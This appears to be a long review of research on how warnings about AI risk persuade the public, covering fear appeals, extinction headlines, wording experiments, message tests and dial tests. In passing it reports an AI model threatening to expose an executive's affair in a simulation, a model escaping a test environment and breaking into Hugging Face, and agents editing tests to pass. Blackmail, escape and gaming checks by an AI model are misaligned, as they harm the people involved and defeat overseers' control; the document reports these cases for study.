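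Fear appeals are messages that try to frighten people into changing their behaviour, such as a warning about lung cancer that urges smokers to quit. Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants, comparing people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, the average effect was 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

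The messages raised fear by one standard deviation on average in the 71 samples where researchers measured it. Frightening people is thus much easier than changing what they think or do about a danger. Campaigners who measured only how alarmed their audience was would probably overestimate their success.

Messages with high levels of threat were not clearly more persuasive than those with moderate levels. In the 21 samples that allowed this comparison, the difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24, which is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Tannenbaum and colleagues think persuasion probably levels off once a message is moderately frightening.

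What the message asked people to do, and whether it told them this would work, seemed to matter more:

| Type of fear appeal | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Says that people can act or that acting works | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Says neither | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |

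Psychologists call assurances like those in the first row efficacy statements. A message about HIV, for example, might say that condoms are easy to use and greatly reduce the risk of infection. Fear appeals without such statements still had a positive effect on average, although one popular theory held that they would backfire. The averages come from different studies, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.21 does not prove that adding an efficacy statement would double a message's effect. The messages with efficacy statements may have dealt with problems that are easier to solve.

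Efficacy is particularly hard to convey in explainers about misalignment. Most of the pooled messages concerned health, where the reader can get a vaccine or stop smoking. No one can protect themselves from a misaligned AI system in that way, and developers and governments control most of the remedies. The nearest equivalent might be to say that writing to a legislator takes ten minutes and that outside audits can catch problems a developer has missed. It is unknown whether this works as well as telling people about a vaccine.

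An efficacy statement can also mislead if the remedy doesn't fit the cause. Telling readers that they can prevent reward hacking by wording their requests carefully might make them feel more capable without making them much safer. Zhong and colleagues found that stricter wording does much less to prevent cheating on larger coding tasks than on small ones.

### Whether reminders of death make people reject a message

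Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings about human extinction will fail because most people will actively dismiss them. They base this partly on terror management theory, the idea that awareness of death causes anxiety and that people protect themselves by defending their self-esteem and their culture's values. If that is right, a warning that AI could kill everyone might make people cling to what they already believe. The warning would fail in this way only if it made people think about death, those thoughts triggered a defence, and the defence weakened the message.

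Asking people to write about their own death makes them only slightly more likely to think of words related to death. In *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), 22 laboratories in 11 countries asked more than 3,400 students to write about either their own death or dental pain. Some then completed 25 word fragments, six of which could form a word related to death. For example, "COFF_ _" could become "coffee" or "coffin". Students who had written about death produced an average of 0.17 more death-related words than those who had written about dental pain. Writing about one's own death is a much stronger reminder of death than a headline about AI, so a headline may have even less effect.

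The timing also contradicted a common version of the theory, which says that people suppress thoughts of death at first but have them again after a delay. Rife and colleagues found that students who read a short article about a hotel before completing the fragments produced fewer words about death than students who started the fragments immediately.

The evidence that thoughts of death make people defensive is weaker. In a 1994 experiment, Americans who had reflected on their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. *Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, reports an attempt to repeat this in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 people. About half the laboratories followed a procedure developed with advice from the original researchers, and the others designed their own from the published article. Neither group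 found the effect.

Klein and colleagues say their result does not prove the effect is unreal. They collected the data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, when attitudes to America may have been unusual. One of the original researchers had objected to the timing. But *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failed replications, one with 101 people in Norway and one with 784 in the United States.

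*Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviews between 643 and 825 studies of death reminders, depending on the analysis. Different statistical corrections for unpublished failures led to conflicting conclusions. Overall, the review concludes that some of the studies probably reflect real effects, but that most had too few participants and many findings may be spurious. It advises researchers planning replications to assume a correlation of 0.18, equivalent to an effect size (Cohen's d) of about 0.37. An effect of that size would not be trivial, but the figure is an assumption for planning new experiments, not an estimate of how people respond to warnings about AI.

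Even a real defensive reaction would not necessarily make a message fail. Terror management theory predicts that mentioning death should help a message that encourages a source of pride, such as keeping fit, and hurt one that discourages a source of pride, such as a tan. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared fear appeals that contained the word "death" with those that did not, and concluded that the results did not support this prediction.

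Their figures slightly support the campaigners. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that did not. The confidence intervals barely overlap (0.04 to 0.27 and 0.25 to 0.44). When researchers measured the outcome more than two weeks later, the averages were 0.35 and 0.46, with wide intervals. Messages that mention death may therefore be somewhat less persuasive, at least at first, though they still moved people in the intended direction on average. The comparison was also between different messages on different subjects, so mentioning death may not have caused the difference.

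Extinction warnings could still perform poorly for other reasons. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that an AI takeover is remote from anything people have experienced, an explanation that is plausible whether or not terror management theory is correct. A warning may also give readers nothing to do. A familiar example could help with the first problem and a specific request with the second, and neither change requires the writer to avoid mentioning death.

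## Experiments with texts about AI risk

Researchers have also given people headlines, articles, stories and arguments about the dangers of AI and measured how their opinions changed. These experiments should be a better guide to how explainers about misalignment affect readers than experiments about smoking or charity. But most of the texts described biased decisions, surveillance, lost jobs or human extinction, and few explained why an AI system might pursue an aim that nobody gave it.

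### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics think that warnings about human extinction distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and faked pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this "distraction hypothesis" with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans.

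In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, one group read five headlines, each followed by a short text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read headlines about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years and how significant they would be, though not every experiment included all three ratings.

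The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Difference in points | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
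| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction accounts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if the headlines had no effect, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

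The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in February they increased it. The only sign that they distracted people from present harms came in May, when readers of the extinction headlines expected those harms to have less impact. The larger June experiment did not reproduce this effect. Judging from its published p-value, the June result is compatible with effects from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a very small distraction remains possible.

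Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd, because a threat to humanity's survival should matter more than a biased hiring program. Some participants may have rated the impact of extinction lower because they didn't expect it to happen, and others may not have clearly understood what they were rating.

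A participant can also rate every danger highly, whereas a regulator with a fixed budget has to choose which ones to address. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the result is evidence against distraction in individual readers but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The same overview cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible, which an experiment on newspaper readers cannot confirm or rule out.

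### A packet of warnings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people seven or eight pages to read. Between January and May 2026, they used Prolific to recruit Americans with no training in computer science, and 815 remained after the researchers excluded those who did poorly on a reading test. Most of them read neutral articles in an experiment on wording. The researchers gave a separate group of 97 a packet of warnings to check that a single session could change anyone's mind.

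This packet is more like an explainer about misalignment than most texts in these experiments. It combined excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic article about simulations in which AI models acted against the companies deploying them. In one simulation, Anthropic's model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

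Participants answered questions before and after reading. To judge the changes, Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times more probable if the text has an effect than if it has none, and a factor of 1/10 means the reverse. Values near 1 are inconclusive. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can therefore provide evidence that a text made no difference.

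After reading the warnings, people took a more negative view of AI's impact on society (Bayes factor 147,324) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 36.87). The evidence favoured little or no change in how much responsibility for harms they assigned to users and developers, or in whether they expected AI to replace human workers. The result for losing control of AI, the belief closest to misalignment, was inconclusive.

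The warning group had no control group, so these results compare the same people before and after the warning. This comparison is most reliable for societal impact, because participants answered the same question both times. On safety testing, participants were first asked whether testing could eliminate flaws, stop hackers and prevent harm, but later whether it could stop harmful uses, false statements and unexpected outcomes. Confidence in testing may have fallen partly because people thought the later problems were harder to test for.

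The change in questions probably also explains the inconclusive result on loss of control. Before reading, participants rated fairly mild statements, such as "AI can influence people's opinions". Afterwards they rated stronger ones, including that humans may be unable to turn off advanced systems. Average agreement fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points among people who read the warnings, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points in the four groups that read neutral articles. The warnings may therefore have increased worry about losing control without raising the average, because the later statements were harder to agree with. This comparison between groups is only weak evidence, since the packets differed in much more than their warnings, and Hou and colleagues did not base their conclusion on it.

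Lower confidence in testing is not clearly good for someone who wants tougher oversight. The Anthropic article described tests that had exposed bad behaviour, so one reader could reasonably conclude that developers should run more of them. Another could conclude that a system that behaves badly in a simulation might learn to behave well only when watched. Both might rate today's tests lower, but the first would want more testing and the second would want a different kind of check.

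Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot. They used a language model to count phrases that described the chatbot in human terms, such as "the chatbot wants to help". People who had read the warnings used more of these phrases afterwards. The researchers call the evidence strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.671 and elsewhere call a higher value, 2.893, weak, so either the label or the number may be a mistake. The pictures shown before and after also differed. If the effect is real, it may make AI harder to understand, because readers who get used to describing AI as a person may also start explaining its failures by human motives.

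### Human-like wording

Many critics want writers to stop describing AI in human terms. The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, recommends avoiding metaphors that imply AI "thinks", "decides" or "knows" on its own. Critics worry that such language makes AI seem more capable than it is and shifts blame from companies to machines.

Hou and colleagues tested whether describing AI in human-like terms changes readers' opinions. They took three articles about large language models and three about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or products, and edited each to make one version with human-like wording and one with plain wording. This produced four packets, one for each combination of topic and wording, and between 162 and 191 people read each packet.

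The plain versions replaced verbs that people associate with human activity, such as "think", with verbs that they don't, such as "process". They also described people using AI systems as tools where the human-like versions described the systems acting by themselves. For example, the human-like version of one article said nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

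The wording made little difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference on 12 of 13 measures, including loss of control, safety testing and the responsibility of users, developers and the AI system. The result was inconclusive on the remaining measure, whether AI would become as good as human teachers. For language models alone, there was weak evidence of an effect on that measure, while the evidence favoured no difference on seven others and was inconclusive on five.

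Other experiments mostly agree. Hou and colleagues cite work by Inie and colleagues, who found that human-like descriptions did not change trust in AI products overall. But in a German experiment with 862 people, readers of a news-style article about AI trusted the technology more when the wording was machine-like. Wording may affect trust without affecting the broader opinions that Hou and colleagues measured.

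These results do not show that the FrameWorks Institute is wrong. The institute wants to correct myths about AI's consciousness and independence, but Hou and colleagues did not ask whether readers thought AI was conscious. A single session also can't show what effect years of headlines about machines that "want" and "decide" might have. Participants had presumably seen many such headlines already, so one more article would have less effect.

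The edits also changed only how the articles described ordinary operations, without adding a motive such as resentment. Pauketat and colleagues, by contrast, presented feelings and independence as facts about their fictional assistant, and readers' beliefs about it changed a great deal. People seem to respond more to claims about a machine than to the verbs used to describe it.

This is fairly good news for a writer explaining the edited tests. Under the rules Hou and colleagues used, "The agent edited the tests" counts as human-like because the agent is acting by itself. Writing that someone used the agent to edit the tests would be false. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the accurate sentence distorts readers' opinions, but this reassurance doesn't extend to writing that the agent was tired of being checked.

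### Named victims in stories about AI

In most earlier experiments on named victims, researchers asked people to give money. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by Tabi Ward and colleagues, describes a test with stories about AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had a version about one victim and a version that gave statistics about the scale of the problem. The researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT and edited them to keep the versions consistent.

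Their 1,794 participants, from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after. Concern rose after both kinds of story, but more after those with a single victim. The extra rise was statistically significant (p = 0.016) but small. With that many participants, this p-value corresponds to a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations, similar to the average that Lee and Feeley found for charitable giving. Because everyone read about a danger, the experiment can't show how much of the overall rise came from the stories rather than from asking the same questions twice.

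Ward and colleagues attribute the advantage to vividness, because participants rated the single-victim stories as more vivid. A figure caption in the post describes these stories as less vivid, but this is almost certainly a slip, since it contradicts both the text and the statistics. The researchers coded single victims as 1 and statistical victims as 2, and the estimated effect on concern through vividness was −0.04. This means that moving from a single victim to statistics made the story less vivid and so reduced concern.

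Even with the caption corrected, the experiment does not prove that vividness caused the extra concern. The researchers varied the type of victim, not the vividness, and inferred the explanation from participants' ratings. Participants might have rated a story as vivid because it alarmed them.

The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was invented, while the others came from news reports. This suggests that a writer does not need a real case to alarm people. But the story is about misuse, since the AI system does exactly what its criminal user wants. A reader could be very worried by it and learn nothing about misalignment.

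The post recommends replacing a well-known example of misalignment, in which someone asks an AI system for an exact copy of a strawberry, down to the cells. Few people can see why that request would be dangerous. It suggests that readers will find it easier to imagine AI systems earning money and renting more computers until there are billions of copies of them. A commenter objected that the strawberry example was devised to illustrate a technical problem, not to alarm anyone. Both may be right, because an example that raises more concern can leave out the problem the original was meant to explain.

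On the website LessWrong, where the post *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* also appeared, another reader doubted that the result applies to warnings about a takeover by highly capable AI. Making such a scenario vivid requires specific details, and the reader thought these could backfire, because a listener who finds one step of an invented takeover silly may dismiss the whole danger. Ward and colleagues did not test a takeover story, so their results neither support nor refute this concern.

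### Arguments with and without replies

Unlike most stories with a victim, public debates usually include the case against worrying, and the research group AI Impacts found signs that a reply can reverse the effect of an argument. The group's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short arguments and gave a new estimate.

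In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counter-arguments under each argument. Twenty-one participants lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. In the main poll, which had no counter-arguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3 percentage points, from 24%.

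AI Impacts believes the counter-arguments caused the difference, which is plausible. But the two versions appeared in separate polls, so respondents were not randomly assigned to them, and the poll with the replies was tiny. AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy". The result still matters because none of the other experiments described here tested a warning about AI alongside a reply to it. The effects in those experiments may be larger than a campaign could expect once its opponents respond.

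One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts presented it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising people's estimates, but third from the top for how compelling people found it. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that people found it compelling because it is quite a good argument that AI will contribute to music. If participants judged it that way, asking people whether an argument is compelling does not show whether it has changed their view of the danger.

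The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as the pace of change or the invention of catastrophic tools. Arguments about dangerous new agents raised them less. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out one of these, a short version of the misalignment argument, in which people build systems that pursue their own goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems capable enough to achieve them. This argument's rank is weak evidence of how persuasive it is, because with 500 people and eleven arguments, only about 45 people read each one.

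The least effective argument was that experts take the risk seriously. A commenter on the results pointed out that the text gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. The median participant's initial estimate was 11%, so the figure may have made extinction seem less likely than many participants had thought. If so, a warning that cites an alarming number can still reassure people whose own estimate was higher.

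The format of the question also affected people's estimates of extinction risk. Those who chose a range by pressing a button gave much lower estimates than those who used a slider or typed a number. One person rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. These estimates are too unstable to show what someone believes about extinction, but comparing randomly assigned groups that used the same format could still be informative.

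### Support for regulation and a pause

In these experiments, concern was easier to change than support for a policy. The clearest comparison comes from a 2025 study in *Science Communication* by Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen. Hou and colleagues cite this study as a reason for including their packet of warnings. In May 2024, Palm and colleagues surveyed a sample of 3,165 Americans that matched the census in age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits or risks, while the control group went straight to the questions.

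The two articles covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care, public safety and education. On education, the favourable one promised personalized teaching, and the unfavourable one warned that students might never learn to write. Neither was about misalignment. The table shows how each article changed answers on scales from 1 to 7, compared with the control group.

| Question | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
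|---|---|---|
| Will AI have good effects on daily life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support further development? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation? | No reduction | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand future problems before releasing more AI? | No clear change | +0.31 |

The article gives identical figures for the second and third questions, so one pair may be a copying error. The warning changed beliefs about AI's effects by 0.80 points and the perceived importance of regulation by 0.21, about a quarter as much. Many people may already have thought regulation important, which left less room for it to rise. Others may have accepted that AI is dangerous without trusting the federal government to control it.

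The warning also reduced confidence in science as a way of solving problems, by 0.22 points. That could be unwelcome to campaigners, because audits and safety tests depend on scientists. People who conclude that science mainly replaces old problems with new ones may doubt that any technical check will help.

The way Palm and colleagues excluded participants could have distorted the results a little. They removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. This rule therefore removed some hurried participants from the article groups but not from the control group, although everyone also had to pass an attention check.

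Palm and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, which used single-sentence messages. In that experiment, support for the development of AI was 58% among people who saw no message, 59% among those who read that it could solve many of the world's problems, and 55% among those who read that it "could spell the end of humanity". A full article may give readers more to think about than one sentence does, but the two experiments also differed in their subjects and questions, so comparing them cannot show how much length matters.

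Favourable messages can also reduce support for regulation, though the article on benefits did not. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans messages about whether AI helps or harms the environment. Positive messages made people more optimistic about AI's environmental impact, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. Reading that AI helps the environment gives people a fairly direct reason to oppose environmental restrictions on it, whereas an article about better teaching and health care gives them no reason to oppose any particular rule.

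The effect of a warning also depends on which measure people are asked to support. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if someone misused it or it escaped control. The fearful version dealt only with the dangers, the hopeful one emphasized promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one began with fear and ended with hope.

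The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed and hopeful ones. After the fearful article, 9% of people rated the threat to humanity "extremely high", compared with 2% in the control group. The share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could have been due to chance. When Roniger asked about a six-month pause in some AI development, the fearful article had the strongest effect. Readers who expect regulation to work have a reason to want an agency, but fear alone may lead people to prefer a pause.

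Roniger's analysis fits this explanation. People who felt more fear tended to support regulation more, but so did people who believed regulation would be effective, and the hopeful article strengthened that belief. This resembles the evidence that frightening health messages work better when they include steps people can take. People also found the hopeful article more credible than the fearful one. But Roniger wrote only one article of each kind, so any other difference between them could have produced the results, and the links with emotion and credibility are correlations. Roniger also warns that the project tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses.

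People who worry about AI don't always support regulating it. Discussing party differences, Roniger said that Republicans already saw more risk from AI but were less supportive of regulation. A more frightening article would do little to change the minds of people who are already worried but object to the proposed regulation. They might respond better to evidence that a particular rule would work, or to a different rule.

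### Emails to legislators

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, tested what catches legislators' attention. They worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators, and randomly varied the message. Some emails told a story, for example about competition with China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. A control version gave only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website.

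All the emails invited legislators to a webinar about AI. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether each legislator clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register, or attended. Stories raised engagement by 30% over the control email, and expert information raised it about as much. Emphasizing economic competition rather than social and ethical problems made little difference in either party.

Schiff and Schiff call the stories "persuasive", but a click is evidence of interest rather than agreement. A legislator who opposes regulation might attend a webinar to prepare a rebuttal, and an assistant may have clicked on the legislator's behalf. The control email also gave recipients less to click on, which could explain some of the difference. No one measured whether the emails changed a vote or a bill.

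The 30% is a relative increase, so the absolute gain could be small. If 30 in every 1,000 recipients responded to the control email, for example, 39 would respond to a story. The gain may still be worthwhile, because sending a different email costs almost nothing.

Legislators may respond differently now. The experiment took place about a year before ChatGPT was released, and legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to engage. If they engaged more because they knew less about AI, legislators today may find an email about it less novel. The experiment does suggest that neither a good story nor good information attracts much more attention from legislators than the other, so a campaign need not choose between them for that reason.

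### What readers understood and remembered

None of these experiments tested whether people understood misalignment. Hoes and Gilardi, Palm and colleagues, and Roniger measured beliefs about how dangerous or beneficial AI is, not about why it misbehaves. Schiff and Schiff measured only engagement. AI Impacts asked participants whether they understood the argument they had read, but people often overestimate their understanding until they have to explain it.

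Hou and colleagues came closest to testing understanding, in the reading test they used to exclude inattentive participants. Its questions included what "goal drift" means (an AI system's objectives gradually shift away from their original purpose) and what Claude had threatened to do. Someone could answer both correctly and still think that Claude threatened the executive out of spite. To test understanding, researchers would have to ask why Claude made the threat, or what it might do in a case the text had not described.

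Roniger identified the same gap, suggesting that future work compare analogies, technical explanations and sample scenarios as ways of conveying the danger from misalignment.

None of the experiments reported a later follow-up of people's beliefs either. Some time passed between the legislators receiving the email and attending the webinar, but attendance doesn't measure what they remembered. The effects of warnings about AI might largely fade within a month, as those of climate fiction did, or last longer because people keep seeing reminders in the news. Hoes and Gilardi were able to identify earlier participants and exclude them from later experiments, so they could probably have invited some back to answer the same questions.

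## Message tests and before-and-after surveys

Advocates and consultants have tested messages about AI risk by asking people which of several messages they find most compelling, recording their reactions while they listen, and surveying audiences before and after a talk. These methods are quicker than a randomized experiment with a control group, which a campaign that has to choose a script within a week will probably not run. Most of the advocates and consultants had some interest in the outcome, and none checked whether people understood misalignment any better.

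### Choosing the best and worst of four messages

Trippenbach and colleagues supported their case against extinction warnings with a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

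This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In an invented example, 100 people see the same four messages:

| Message about | Chosen as most compelling | Chosen as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 50 | 5 | +45 |
| Children | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| Extinction | 5 | 60 | −55 |

The score is the first number minus the second. On an ordinary rating scale, many people would give all four messages high marks, and a generous person's 8 might mean the same as a strict person's 5. MaxDiff avoids both problems by making everyone choose between messages. Participants also don't have to sort all 18 messages at once. In the real survey, each message appeared about 3,500 times, enough for a reliable ranking.

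Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. The paper's summary calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could write on a theme. The mental health theme scored badly mainly because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning people chose the other two as best about as often as worst. The extinction theme might also have scored higher with better messages.

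The bigger problem is that a preferred message may not be persuasive. In the example, the scores add up to zero because people pick a worst message each time they pick a best one, so some messages must score below zero even if all four would change people's minds. People may also prefer a message because they already agree with it. If the jobs message raised support for outside audits from 60% to 61%, and the extinction message raised it from 60% to 66%, readers could still pick the jobs message as the most compelling, and MaxDiff would rank the less persuasive message first.

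People may also judge persuasiveness badly, as they seemed to do with the decoy argument in the AI Impacts poll. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which campaign staff, pollsters and advocates were no more accurate than members of the public at predicting the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues.

The researchers' own focus groups gave reason to doubt the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The ranking was supposed to predict whether a message would lead people to contact a legislator, but a message about jobs could be compelling without leading anyone to do so.

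A better-designed study also found that extinction was a weak theme. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a randomized trial from March 2026 by Social Change Lab, with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. Human extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100. The trial still measured only stated intentions, but it did so after people had read about the subject at some length.

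The ranking is also of limited use to a writer who wants to explain misalignment. AI can take someone's job while doing exactly what its developers and users want, so even a very successful campaign about jobs might teach people nothing about misalignment. Harm to children is sometimes more relevant. Trippenbach and colleagues mention chatbots that companies have optimized for engagement. A chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking regardless of the harm is somewhat like an agent that edits tests, in that both do well on a poor measure.

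The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State. Seismic describes itself on Idealist's *Seismic Foundation* page as a "center of marketing excellence" that wants to make AI more culturally prominent. Its staff therefore have an interest in showing that the choice of message matters. But the authors say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they were not predisposed to find such warnings ineffective.

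### Dial tests before and after a real incident

In a dial test, people turn a dial or move a slider as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages they like and dislike. The consultancy Engagious ran two rounds in the summer of 2026, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It published the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

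In late July, Engagious tested a first script, which gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, in mid-August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

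The size and cause of the effect are unclear. Focus groups are usually small, and Engagious does not report how many people took part or how they scored the scripts. There was no control group, so any difference between the people in the two rounds could have affected the result. Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. It also admitted in the new script that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive.

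The finding that the executives' warnings failed is easier to believe because it fits other evidence. The argument from expert opinion did worst in the AI Impacts poll. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) also found that 67% of respondents distrusted statements by government and industry leaders that AI would not cause widespread job losses, while 26% trusted them. People who think executives will say anything to help their companies have little reason to believe them when they predict disaster.

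Participants in the second round brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several other films and programmes about dangerous machines. Engagious suggests that the script's reference to Hollywood may have prompted this. The comparison may have made the story easier to follow, but it could also have led people to think the model was hostile. Engagious did not report asking participants why they thought the model broke out, so it is impossible to tell whether it did.

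Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, which weakens the case for making people fear catastrophe at all. The policies in the revised script included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general, while some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. Other polling suggests that support for rules is already high. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group, voters preferred compulsory to voluntary review of the most capable models before release by nearly three to one.

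Engagious sells this kind of work. On the company's website, *Swing Voter Project* calls Engagious the leader in "scientifically testing and refining" messages for businesses and campaigns. A failed script that succeeds after a rewrite is good advertising for that service. Engagious also tested an optimistic script from the other side and judged its arguments weak, but opponents with their own consultants might write a stronger one.

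### Whether the two results conflict

Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction was the least compelling theme, and ten months later Engagious reported that a script about catastrophe had won over sceptics. Both results could be right, because a danger can become more plausible to people and still come last when they have to choose. Extinction was ranked against jobs and children in the first study, while people in the dial test heard about jobs, children and privacy before catastrophe.

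The break-in may also have changed what people find plausible. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a takeover is hard to take seriously because it is so remote from experience. If they are right, a real case of a model escaping a test should make it easier to take seriously, and the ranking might look different today. Social Change Lab's trial also predates the break-in.

However, the second script was more concrete as well as more factual. A story about a model breaking out of a test is easier to picture than a list of worried executives. Given Green and Brock's results with fiction, the story might have worked just as well if Engagious had made it up. But people who heard the first script objected that it was conjecture, and an invented story would not have answered that objection.

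An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups and give each group the same script with a different middle section: the executives' warnings, the true story of the break-in, the same events presented as hypothetical, or nothing. If the true story worked better than the hypothetical one, its truth would matter. If the two worked equally well and both worked better than the warnings, concreteness would be the better explanation. A new MaxDiff survey could then show whether a message about the break-in can compete with messages about jobs.

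### An evening at Harvard

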